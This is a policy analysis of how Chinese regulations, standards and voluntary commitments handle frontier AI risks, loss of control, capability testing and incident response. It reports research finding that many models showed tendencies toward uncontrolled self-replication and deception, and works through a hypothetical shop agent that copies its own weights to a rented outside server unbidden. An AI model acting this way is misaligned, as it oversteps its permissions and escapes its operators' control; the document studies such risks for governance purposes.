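Chinese regulation has a similar gap. According to Concordia AI's summary of an article in *Science*, a group of Chinese experts explain that the country's rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. The group includes Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two expert proposals for an AI law, and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The experts think the exemptions have helped innovation, but they suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models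 because people might misuse open models in extreme ways. They also urge developers to provide more evidence of their safety measures.

### What Chinese companies promised

Seventeen Chinese companies had already endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The commitments came from the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT, and the signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. According to Concordia AI, the companies pledged to fund safety teams, manage risks from development to deployment, and test their models rigorously, for instance by red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They also made pledges on data security, infrastructure, transparency and research on the safety of AI agents and robots.

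Concordia AI called the Chinese companies' commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken, but noted that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. A company could keep all the Chinese commitments, as Concordia AI lists them, and still release a model after finding an alarming capability in a test.

Nobody could force the companies to comply, but CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which use capability thresholds. CAICT thus openly acknowledged foreign sources, which the CAC's notice on Framework 2.0 does not do, but these were the policies of American companies,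 not a statement by scientists.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched an extended version in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, seven weeks before Framework 2.0, at a session that Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao attended. CAICT led the work. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. Some people in the network had also helped write the international documents. Xue Lan, a member of the planning committee for the Singapore Consensus, had introduced CnAISDA to the public in Paris that February, and Yao had given the keynote speech.

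CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the earlier pledges. Companies promise to strengthen their assessment of how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. The text does not specify those fields or scenarios, or mention weapons or loss of control by name.

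The pledge on testing is more specific, but it covers different subjects. Companies are to have experts red-team a model before they release or update it. Tests of large models should focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A model that could design a pathogen might still do well on all of these tests.

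The nearest thing to a threshold is a promise to set "realistic security and safety risk baselines". The Chinese wording (符合实际需求) means that the baselines should fit actual needs, which each company decides for itself. The text does not require a company to publish its baseline or to stop work when a model falls short of it. CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies through disclosure and test verification, but the announcement does not name the companies or set a penalty for breaking a promise. The scientists' influence is plausible, given who was involved, but the final text contains no thresholds or required responses that an outsider could check, even if the scientists pressed for them.

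### Red lines and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, and Concordia AI published a much more demanding text in the same month. In their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, they set out red lines, which mark intolerable risks, and yellow lines, which give early warning. Together the lines create three zones:

- Green: the developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
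- Yellow: the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control who can use the model.
- Red: the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

Evaluators decide which zone a model belongs in by considering its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible. Framework 2.0 also considers where people use a model. Unlike Framework 2.0, this analysis can place a model in the red zone before anyone has deployed it, and it attaches a response to each zone.

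The laboratory applied the framework to recent models in a technical report, also from July 2025. It tested for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

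This framework bears the clearest trace of the international scientific documents of any Chinese text on evaluation. It combines a dangerous ability, a threshold fixed in advance and a required response, and its yellow lines closely resemble the early-warning thresholds from Venice. The personal links are also strong. Staff of the laboratory contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group for the interim Safety Report. Western company policies had similar structures, so the framework may draw on both those policies and the scientific documents.

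The framework was available two months before Framework 2.0, so TC260 could have used it, although the grading scheme may have been nearly finished by then. A committee that wanted one set of rules for hospitals, banks and broadcasters may also have had little use for red lines on self-replicating AI.

The framework has no signatories. No company has to follow it, and neither of the organisations that wrote it can inspect a developer. A company may still adopt parts of it voluntarily, as DeepSeek did when it used the framework's red-line categories in December 2026.

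| Voluntary text | Who adopted it | Thresholds | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies from several countries, three of them Chinese | Each company sets its own | No binding enforcement |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | None among the pledges Concordia AI lists | CAICT asked for details |
| CnAISDA commitments, July 2025 | Launched by CnAISDA members; announcement names no signatory companies | Each company sets its own baselines | CAICT promised disclosure and tests |
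| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, July 2025 | No signatories | Red and yellow lines | Authors test models themselves |

Concordia AI has since gone further with independent testing through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Such results can embarrass a company but do not oblige it to act.

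### The safety benchmark of July 2026

The government's own testing plans were more conventional. On 13 July 2026, two days before TC260 released its draft standard, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre thought existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance.

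The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress testing and automated fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to find failures. According to Chen, the benchmark is meant to limit false statements and data leaks and to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

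Within these dimensions, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements* of February 2024 also lists 31 risks in five categories, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The research centre probably adopted that list, which is also the basis for the binding security tests for generative AI services. Chen's account of the benchmark includes no tests for self-copying, resistance to human control or help with weapons.

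The omission may reflect the priorities of a ministry responsible for industry, which may care more about faults that companies encounter every day. Lack of technical skill does not fully explain it, since CAICT, under the same ministry, had already tested coding models for misuse in cyberattacks.

The jailbreak tests could still reduce severe risks, since a model that resists jailbreaks is harder to misuse for any purpose, including making weapons. But they measure how well a model refuses requests, not the knowledge it contains, so a good score offers little assurance once someone has retrained an open-weight model to comply.

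## Monitoring after deployment and response to incidents

Testing before release cannot show everything a model will do once millions of people use it. The scientists and TC260 both want someone to monitor AI systems after release and respond to incidents, and they agree more closely on this than on capability thresholds. But China's cybersecurity authorities were handling incidents this way long before the scientists wrote about AI, so the agreement could easily have arisen without the scientists' influence.

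### What the scientists mean by monitoring

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report discusses monitoring together with intervention. Developers can monitor a deployed system's inputs, outputs, internal workings and effects on the world. If they find a problem, they can block an action or pass the decision to a person. The report warns that human review is a limited safeguard, because many systems act too fast for a person to check and people tend to trust automated answers too much.

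The Singapore Consensus includes familiar tools such as off-switches and procedures for overriding a system. It also calls for research on monitoring that would still work if a very capable system tried to undermine it, a problem most monitoring software doesn't have to solve.

Incident reporting lets other companies benefit from what one company's monitoring finds. A developer that finds its model helping users write malware can fix its own product, but other developers learn of the problem only if the first one reports it. In Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists asked for incident reporting and contingency plans.

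### Framework 2.0 on systems in operation

Framework 2.0 covers many of the same topics. Geopolitechs gives examples of the framework's advice for each stage of a system's life, along with its broader governance measures. Because TC260 arranged the advice by stage, readers sometimes have to infer who should follow it. The last column below lists who that most likely is.

| Measure | Place in Framework 2.0 | Who would act |
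|---|---|---|
| Version rollback | Research and development | The model's developer |
| Checking outside tools for vulnerabilities | Deployment | The company building the application |
| Logging and watermarking | Operation | The company running the service |
| Keeping sensitive data out of prompts, avoiding overuse | Use | Users |
| Complaint channels | Governance measures | Authorities, industry bodies and service providers |
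| Shared risk databases | Governance measures | Authorities and industry |

A developer can respond to faults found in operation with a version rollback, but only if it has kept a working copy of the previous model. Logs let investigators reconstruct what a system did and who was using it. A watermark, a hidden or visible mark in AI-generated content, helps them trace a fake video to the service that made it, but it doesn't help them investigate an agent that deletes files or moves money.

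Complaint channels work when the person harmed notices the harm. A patient who receives dangerous medical advice may complain, but a user who obtains working attack code has good reason not to report it, so a company has to detect such misuse through its own monitoring or warnings from others. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 also calls for countries to share information on AI threats as they emerge.

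SESEC expects advice organized by stage to leave fewer gaps than the advice in Framework 1.0, which was organized by type of party. That is plausible when one company trains, deploys and runs a model, but less clear when a hospital downloads an open-weight model and a contractor adapts it. The hospital would presumably keep the logs, but it could return to an earlier version only if it or the contractor had saved one, and the original developer might never hear about a fault.

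Most of Framework 2.0's provisions on monitoring and incident response can be explained without a scientific source. Framework 1.0 already covered monitoring, incident reporting and the sharing of threat information. Logging requirements predate both frameworks. Since 2017, the Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

### The emergency response guide

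A week after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 published a practice guide on responding to security emergencies in generative AI services. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) and other reports date the guide's release to 22 September 2025. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) gives the issue date as 15 September, the same day as Framework 2.0. The committee may have formally issued the guide that day and put it online a week later.

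TC260 had started on the guide much earlier, publishing a draft on 18 December 2024 and taking comments until the end of that month (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened consultation on TC260 guide*). The draft already contained the main types of incident and the stages of response (Werner 2024, *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*). Because it appeared about six weeks before the first full Safety Report, that report cannot be the source of the incident types or the response stages.

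As a practice guide, the document is voluntary. Concordia AI describes three types of incident:

- Content security: a service produces harmful or illegal information, as existing Chinese AI standards define it. This includes explaining techniques for cyberattack, hacking or data theft.
- Data security: someone leaks or alters data, or poisons it, which means planting bad examples in the training data to change how a model behaves.
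- Cyberattacks: attackers tamper with a model, for instance, or flood a service with requests until it stops working.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories instead of three. Both counts may be right. China's 2023 national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, GB/T 20986, has ten categories, including information content, data security and network attacks. TC260 may have kept all ten and elaborated on these three, the most relevant to AI.

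A company rates the seriousness of an incident on four levels, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society. The table's examples for the first two levels come from Concordia AI, and the other two are invented.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1, especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2, major | A mass leak of sensitive personal data |
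| 3, significant | An attack that shuts down a city's AI tax helpline for a day |
| 4, general | A shop's chatbot insults a few customers before staff correct it |

The response has four stages. In preparation, a company sets up a response team, decides who must be told about what, holds drills and keeps its test questions up to date. In monitoring and early warning, it watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and its system traffic, with automatic alerts. During the emergency, staff classify the incident, activate the plan, contain the damage and report to the regulator if the incident is significant. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model. Afterwards, the company audits the incident and revises its plans and training.

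In one of the draft's case studies, an AI system gives misleading medical information. Monitoring would ideally catch the false answers before many patients acted on them. The company could then block the topic or suspend the service, and later include in its tests the questions that had produced the false answers. The procedure is sensible and fairly complete for this kind of fault. According to MLex, the guide also contains measures for government agencies to take.

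The guide is much less useful against the dangers that concern the scientists most. Concordia AI found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks but none to other dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons, or to loss of control. Trivium China called the document a "content control standard" in its headline, though it noted that the guide also covers other risks, including cyberattacks. The omission of loss of control is striking because TC260 had just recommended monitoring and emergency response in Framework 2.0 to stop such incidents from spreading.

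This may be because TC260 had settled the guide's incident types by December 2024, nine months before it made preventing loss of control a principle. Revising them would have meant reopening a nearly finished text. The committee may also have considered loss-of-control incidents too unlikely to need a procedure yet.

### A model that copies itself to an outside server

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had been studying one such incident, uncontrolled self-replication. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, which Concordia AI summarises, they put AI agents in two situations where copying themselves might seem useful, a sudden rise in the load on a system and a cut in the computing resources available to the agent. They divided self-replication into four steps: the agent notices that its situation calls for action, forms an intention to copy itself, makes the copy and checks that the copy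 has achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, although the researchers, unlike those at Fudan, had not told the models to replicate.

Suppose an online shop runs a customer service agent on its own computers. On a busy sales day, the agent uses the shop's cloud account to rent a server from another company, copies its own weights and software there, and starts the copy. The agent takes no customer records, and nobody told it to do any of this.

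The shop's response team first has to choose a type of incident. Content security does not fit, since the agent produced no harmful content. Data security is closer, because the weights are valuable data and are now outside the shop's systems, but no outsider stole or leaked them. A cyberattack requires an attacker, and here the shop's own system did the damage using access the shop had given it. If TC260 did keep the ten categories of the 2023 standard, the best match would be abnormal behaviour. The team could then file the incident, but that category is meant for unusual access and traffic on a network, not for an AI system acting on its own.

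The severity rating is a bigger problem. The service is not very important, the shop has lost only the price of renting a server, and society has suffered no harm. The incident would probably be level 4, and the shop might conclude that it was not significant enough to report. If the agent had taken a large file of sensitive customer records with it, the incident could rise to level 2, but only because of the records. None of the three dimensions covers whether the shop can find every copy of the agent and shut it down, which is central to the Safety Report's definition of loss of control.

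A team could argue for a higher level by counting the harm the copy might do later. The example of misinformation "threatening" national security suggests that the guide allows some potential harm to count. But people short of time and worried about the company's reputation would find the lower level easier to defend.

The rest of the procedure would work better. Moving a large model's weights creates a lot of outgoing traffic, which an automatic alert should catch. Suspending the service would stop only the original agent, so the cloud company would have to remove the copy. If the cloud company were abroad, the shop would probably need help. The national emergency response centre, CNCERT, has long worked with foreign response teams on malicious servers outside China, and the same contacts could help with an escaped copy. But that help depends on someone reporting the incident, and the low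 severity rating makes a report less likely.

### The older rules for cybersecurity incidents

China's older incident rules help explain the awkward fit. Concordia AI notes that the guide closely parallels the country's standards for managing cybersecurity incidents. A 2007 national guidance document, the predecessor of the 2023 standard, already graded incidents by the importance of the information system, the losses to it and the effect on society. Its four levels had the same names as those in the AI guide.

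Other parts of the government use the same scale, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in its emergency plan for data security incidents, issued in late 2024. The plan grades incidents by their effect on national security, company networks, production and the economy, and lists the Emergency Response Law first among its legal bases. Local governments have similar documents. For example, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Preparation guidelines for government departments' information security emergency plans* (2025) is a draft revision of a 2018 standard.

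Cybersecurity teams in many countries use roughly the same four stages of response. Since 2004, the American standards institute NIST has divided the handling of computer security incidents into preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review afterwards. TC260 therefore combined a common procedure with a Chinese severity scale, then added details that matter for AI, such as poisoned training data and retraining.

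| Feature | Older cybersecurity rules | Scientists' documents | 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching systems in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping or restricting a system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four severity levels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grading by importance, business loss and social harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that resists or escapes control | No | Yes | No |

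The first three rows could support either origin, but in the last three, where the two possible sources differ, the guide follows the older cybersecurity rules, including by leaving out the danger that the scientists had added. A drafter could have written the guide without reading the Singapore Consensus, by taking the incident standard and replacing "information system" with "generative AI service".

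The scientists at the Venice meeting may still have helped make an emergency guide for AI seem necessary, even if TC260 filled it with older material. TC260 published its draft three months after the meeting, but it had called for emergency plans and drills in Framework 1.0, published in the same month as the meeting. Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to apply emergency management to AI could have helped advance the draft, though it came too late to have started it.

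The guide is therefore best understood as part of an older practice that is consistent with the scientists' views. TC260 and the scientists could have taken the idea from a common source, because proposals for AI incident reporting also borrow from fields such as aviation and cybersecurity, where people had long recorded accidents to learn from them.

Despite this origin, Concordia AI expects that the guide's response teams and reporting channels could later serve for frontier risks too, and the case of the copied agent supports that. Companies that have held drills for data leaks will respond faster to an escaped model than companies that have held none. For the guide to cover such a model properly, TC260 would need to add a type of incident in which the AI system itself is the cause, and make the severity rating depend partly on whether people can still stop the system.

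### Developments since the guide

As of early December 2026, TC260 does not appear to have revised the guide or made it a national standard. The committee's Framework 3.0 of September 2026 keeps a chapter of advice on running AI applications. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state broadcaster CNR, says companies should improve their emergency procedures so they can detect, locate and deal with problems. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said in the same report that industry bodies could pass incident notices to users and security companies and help develop industry and national standards.

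The closest later project is an international standard on responding to the risks of generative AI systems. Xinhua reported on 24 November 2026 that China and several other countries were drafting it. China's market regulator described it as the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The regulator gave deepfakes and model poisoning as examples of the risks, and both fit the types of incident in TC260's guide.

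## Which concepts reached binding rules and national standards

By December 2026, post-deployment monitoring was the only one of the three main concepts to become a legal duty for AI companies in China. Companies have to watch for illegal content, data leaks and harm to users. None of the main AI rules or finished national standards requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities. Loss of control appears in plans and policy papers, but not in any binding requirement for companies.

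### Plans, research and promises

The least binding recent text is a self-discipline convention for AI agents, which twenty organisations launched at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. They included Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and the think tank CAICT, according to People's Daily Online's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The convention covers trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them. Like the company commitments of 2024 and 2025, it carries no legal penalty.

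TC260's draft AI Safety Standards System of January 2025 has more official weight, but it is a plan for standards and contains no requirements. Of the standards documents, it comes closest to the scientists' concerns. It lists 24 standards, some finished and some still to be written. Concordia AI found plans for new standards on loss of control, safety alignment, testing benchmarks, risk assessment and agent safety, as well as existing work on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The proposed "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" would address loss of control. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it, and as of early December 2026 TC260 does not appear to have issued it as a national standard.

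The draft dates from January 2025, and the first full International AI Safety Report came out only on the 29th of that month, so TC260 can hardly have taken the idea of a loss-of-control standard from it. The interim report of May 2024 remains a possible source, but TC260 wrote the draft to carry out Framework 1.0, which already had a sentence on AI seizing control. The committee was therefore planning work on loss of control eight months before it made preventing it a principle in Framework 2.0, which makes it seem less likely that the principle was borrowed from abroad in 2025.

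In December 2024, the industry ministry set up a standards committee, which published a draft guide the following March. The guide proposed standards on interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its answers), risk classification and agent safety. The committee aimed to finish them in two to three years. They would be industry standards, which rank below national ones.

By 2026 TC260 was concentrating on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 90-page research report in which the committee sorts agent risks by function (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting) and identifies eleven threats. Most are operational faults, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia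 AI interprets as showing some concern about loss of human control.

TC260 proposed eight new standards in the report and prioritized six of them for the next one to two years. A general framework for agent security comes first, and the others include security testing and cooperation among several agents. Concordia AI, whose staff contributed to the international scientific documents, has joined TC260's new working group on AI safety, so people who know those documents well can now comment on Chinese standards from within the group.

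TC260 issued an emergency response guide in September 2025 and ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications in May 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the 2026 guidelines as non-mandatory.

### How a voluntary text gains force

Companies nevertheless follow some voluntary texts closely. The security requirements for generative AI, for example, began as a technical document and are now a national standard that few providers could safely ignore.

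The process started with the CAC's interim measures on generative AI, which are binding and have been in force since 15 August 2023. Companies must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if they offer the public a service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not specify which tests a company should run or what result is good enough. Regulators narrowed the final version to programs available to the public, leaving out research and development (Teng 2023).

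TC260 filled the gap with its *Basic Safety Requirements* of 29 February 2024. The committee told providers to assess their service against the document when they filed, and to submit the results. Many of the criteria are numerical. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions drawn from a separate set that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of those drawn from a set that it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

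The regulators who handled filings then used the document to judge applications. A company could legally demonstrate the safety of its service in some other way, but most would rather run the tests than try to persuade an official working from TC260's list while their competitors were already on the market.

The text finally became a recommended national standard. China's standards administration released the final version on 25 April 2025 with two related standards, one on training data and one on data annotation, in which people label or rate examples for a model to learn from. All three took effect in November 2025. They are legally voluntary, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that regulators treat them as requirements in practice, because providers must submit material such as keyword lists and test sets when they register.

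The text changed before the standards became final. Under the final version, a service that works in several languages must be tested in more than one. Models that run on a user's own device have to meet the same moderation standards as others, although it is unclear how anyone could enforce this for open-source models. Developers have to fine-tune a model on at least 200 examples for each risk. But the required share of safety examples in the annotated data fell from 30 percent to 3 percent.

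TC260 also removed the only passage on frontier risks, a February 2024 clause that covered the scientists' concerns about deception, self-replication and weapons. The clause was missing from both the draft and the final version of the national standard that gave the requirements legal weight.

The reason may be that an inspector can count how many of a thousand answers are unacceptable, but no provider can prove that it has been cautious about self-replication. TC260 may also have thought long-term risks fit better in the AI Safety Governance Framework, since it released the framework's first version four months after the draft standard. In either case, a concept in Framework 2.0 can bind companies by this route only if someone turns it into a test with a pass mark and a regulator has an occasion, such as a filing, to demand the result.

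A framework can influence companies without a formal test. In the state television interview on Framework 3.0, republished by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, the law professor Wen Yuheng called the framework a ruler (尺子) that supervisors can use to measure a company. Wen also said that companies that follow it voluntarily will gain credit with consumers. Framework 2.0 had the same legal status, so Wen's comments would apply to it too. Both versions are quasi-binding at most, because a company faces consequences for ignoring them only if a supervisor decides to use them.

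A supervisor could easily check whether a company keeps logs or has a complaint channel. It would be much harder to fault a company for doing too little to prevent loss of control, because TC260 has not defined the term or set a level that a model must not reach.

### Agents, from policy opinions to device licences

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency NDRC and the industry ministry published joint opinions on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of "AI plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy. Such opinions guide other government bodies and let companies know what to expect, but nobody can be fined under them. The opinions on agents are the most authoritative Chinese text on the subject to mention loss of control, though apparently only in the sense of an agent malfunctioning in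 use.

China soon followed with a series of seven national standards on how agents connect with one another, as Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026) reports. The article, which the CAC posted on its website, also lists uncontrolled behaviour (行为失控) among the risks holding back the use of agents, along with privacy leaks and agents exceeding their permissions.

Six months after the opinions, the industry ministry gave standards on agents some force by adding conditions to the network access licence that phones and similar devices must get from it. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) describes the conditions, which the ministry announced on 6 November. If a phone, tablet or wearable device comes with an agent already installed, its licence test must check the agent against the relevant standards. The wording is softer for the seven interconnection standards, which manufacturers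 "should refer to" (应参考) when they give each agent a unique identity code. A manufacturer could argue that it had considered the standard and chosen another solution, but it would risk its licence.

The conditions still apply after a device goes on sale. Manufacturers must keep licensed devices consistent with the version that passed, report major changes and have the changed device tested. Before they upgrade devices online, experts must assess the upgrade plan, according to Xinhua's report on the notice. This is useful because an update can quickly give a harmless assistant new abilities. But the ministry covers permissions, communications, data security, users' rights, the execution of tasks and fraud. Neither report mentions a test of whether an agent can copy itself or resist being switched off.

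The regulators' filing system may soon cover agents too. A new five-year plan from the Party's central commission for cybersecurity and informatisation calls for better assessment and filing of agents, models that run on users' devices, and human-like interactive services. Zhao Jingwu (2026), a law professor at Beihang University, discusses the plan in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*. Filing would give regulators an opportunity to demand test results for agents, and TC260's planned agent standards could supply the tests. If TC260's experts also managed to write a test for loss of control, the concept could become a practical requirement without a new law.

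### Labels, companion services and ethics committees

A subject that suits a regulator can reach both binding rules and a mandatory national standard, as the labelling of AI-generated content did. The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September, two weeks before Framework 2.0 came out. Providers must add a visible or audible label to AI-generated material that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with details such as the provider's name and a content number. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out what the labels must look like.

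A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then make the user's responsibilities clear and keep a record for at least six months. The platforms' duties are a kind of monitoring after release, but they monitor content. The rules do not deal with loss of control or dangerous abilities.

Labelling went further towards binding rules and national standards than loss of control did. This had little to do with which danger is worse. Labels are cheap to add, and an inspector can see at once whether one is missing. The CAC had required them for some synthetic media since January 2023, and they serve its long-standing interest in knowing where online content comes from. Nobody has a comparable way to inspect a company's defences against a power-seeking model.

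The CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to Concordia AI, they cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exempt tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. When a user appears to be in serious danger, for instance by talking of suicide, the provider must help and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

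To meet that duty, a company has to follow conversations as they happen, so the rules make post-deployment monitoring compulsory for these services. The company has to look for distress in the user rather than signs that the system is acting against its operators. The December 2025 draft also required a person to take over the conversation in cases of distress, a modest example of human control over an AI system. After the consultation, the regulators replaced this with a softer duty to intervene. Concordia AI thinks they generally removed requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale.

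Rules on ethics review cover the research that the generative AI measures leave out. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. A committee must review a project before it goes ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. Institutions can have an outside service centre do the review, but the same centre may not carry out both reviews of one project.

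A committee could use this power to ask whether a planned model might escape human control or help someone make a weapon, but as Concordia AI describes them, the measures do not require it to. What committees examine will depend largely on the standards for assessing ethical risks, which CAICT and another institute were still planning. There is no model to test before a project starts, so committees would also have to review the project again after training to judge the model's capabilities. With standards that cover these risks and a second review, ethics review would be a good place to evaluate frontier capabilities, because it applies even to models that no customer has used.

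### The Cybersecurity Law

The revised Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking Chinese text in force with a general provision on AI. The legislature's Standing Committee adopted the revision on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision.

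The article assigns all of these tasks to the state, so a developer cannot violate it. Concordia AI points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for developers. It also does not address specific dangers, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

Zhao gives the article more weight. He thinks it provides a legal basis for determining the respective duties of developers, providers, deployers and users of agents. This matters because harm from an agent can have several causes. For example, a user may grant too many permissions while a third party plants malicious text on a web page that the agent reads. Zhao wants to extend the duties of network operators to all four groups, according to how much control each has over the risk, and to use logs and audits of the agent's behaviour to determine what each party caused.

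These two views are compatible. A regulator can cite Article 20 when it writes a rule on monitoring AI risks, and a court may use it to interpret older duties. Companies have no new obligations under Article 20 until a regulator or court uses it in one of these ways.

The law's older provisions already require AI companies, as network operators, to keep logs, protect their systems and report security incidents. Under CAC measures that took effect on 1 November 2025, most operators have four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An AI company whose customer database leaks faces the same deadline as a bank or an online shop.

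### General duties and frontier duties

The table compares the main texts. "General" means a provision applies to ordinary faults and harms and is not aimed at the most dangerous abilities of AI.

| Text | Date | Legal status | Loss of control | Frontier capability evaluation | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 draft standards system | January 2025 | Draft plan | New standard planned | General benchmarks and risk assessment planned | Not among the reported plans |
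| TC260 agent report | Spring 2026 | Research report | Indirectly, through limits on autonomy | General security testing proposed | Ways for people to intervene |
| Emergency response guide | September 2025 | Voluntary guide | No | No | General |
| Generative AI security standards | In force November 2025 | Voluntary, but required in practice | No | No | General, of prompts and outputs |
| Opinions on agents | May 2026 | Policy document | Yes, apparently as malfunction | None reported | None reported |
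| Licence conditions for devices with agents | November 2026 | Binding through the licence | None reported | None reported | General, for upgrades and major changes |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | Binding, with a mandatory standard | No | No | General, of online content |
| Companion rules | In force July 2026 | Binding | None reported | None reported | General, for users in danger |
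| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Binding | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force January 2026 | Law, but no duty on companies | No | No | A task for the state |

Loss of control appears only in texts that are not binding on companies. Monitoring appears at nearly every level, but each binding version developed from older regulation, such as rules on content control, network security, phone licensing or the protection of minors. Regulators would very probably have written these binding versions without the scientists' documents, so none of them is a trace of those documents.

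General and frontier duties differ in what triggers them. A general duty starts when a company offers a service, a customer's data leaks or an answer breaks the law, while a frontier duty would start when a model reached a certain dangerous ability, even if nothing had gone wrong.

Suppose a developer finds in its own tests that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a toxin. The generative AI measures do not apply yet, because the public cannot use the model. An ethics committee may have approved the project before anyone knew the model could do this. None of the AI rules in the table requires the developer to report the finding or stop work. If the company later launches the model as a chatbot, it will have to pass the content tests, but it can do so with a good filter even if the knowledge remains in the model.

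General duties could still help with severe dangers. A filter that blocks instructions for crime will stop some requests about weapons, and logs would help investigators find out who made those requests. The CAC also has considerable discretion over filings and could delay a service that worried it, even if no written standard covered the danger. But companies can't prepare for an unwritten threshold, and outsiders can't check whether officials applied it.

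### Plans for an AI law

Caixin reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned a draft to be submitted to the legislature, but its 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI.

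Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one of the scholars' drafts, denied that this was a retreat. According to Concordia AI, she described a gradual approach in which the legislature would add AI provisions to laws it was already revising, regulators would pass small, targeted rules, and a comprehensive law would come last. Events have largely followed this description. For example, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers reviewed a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles in August 2026. Local legislatures have also been writing their own AI rules, which Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes as a trial run for national safety regulation.

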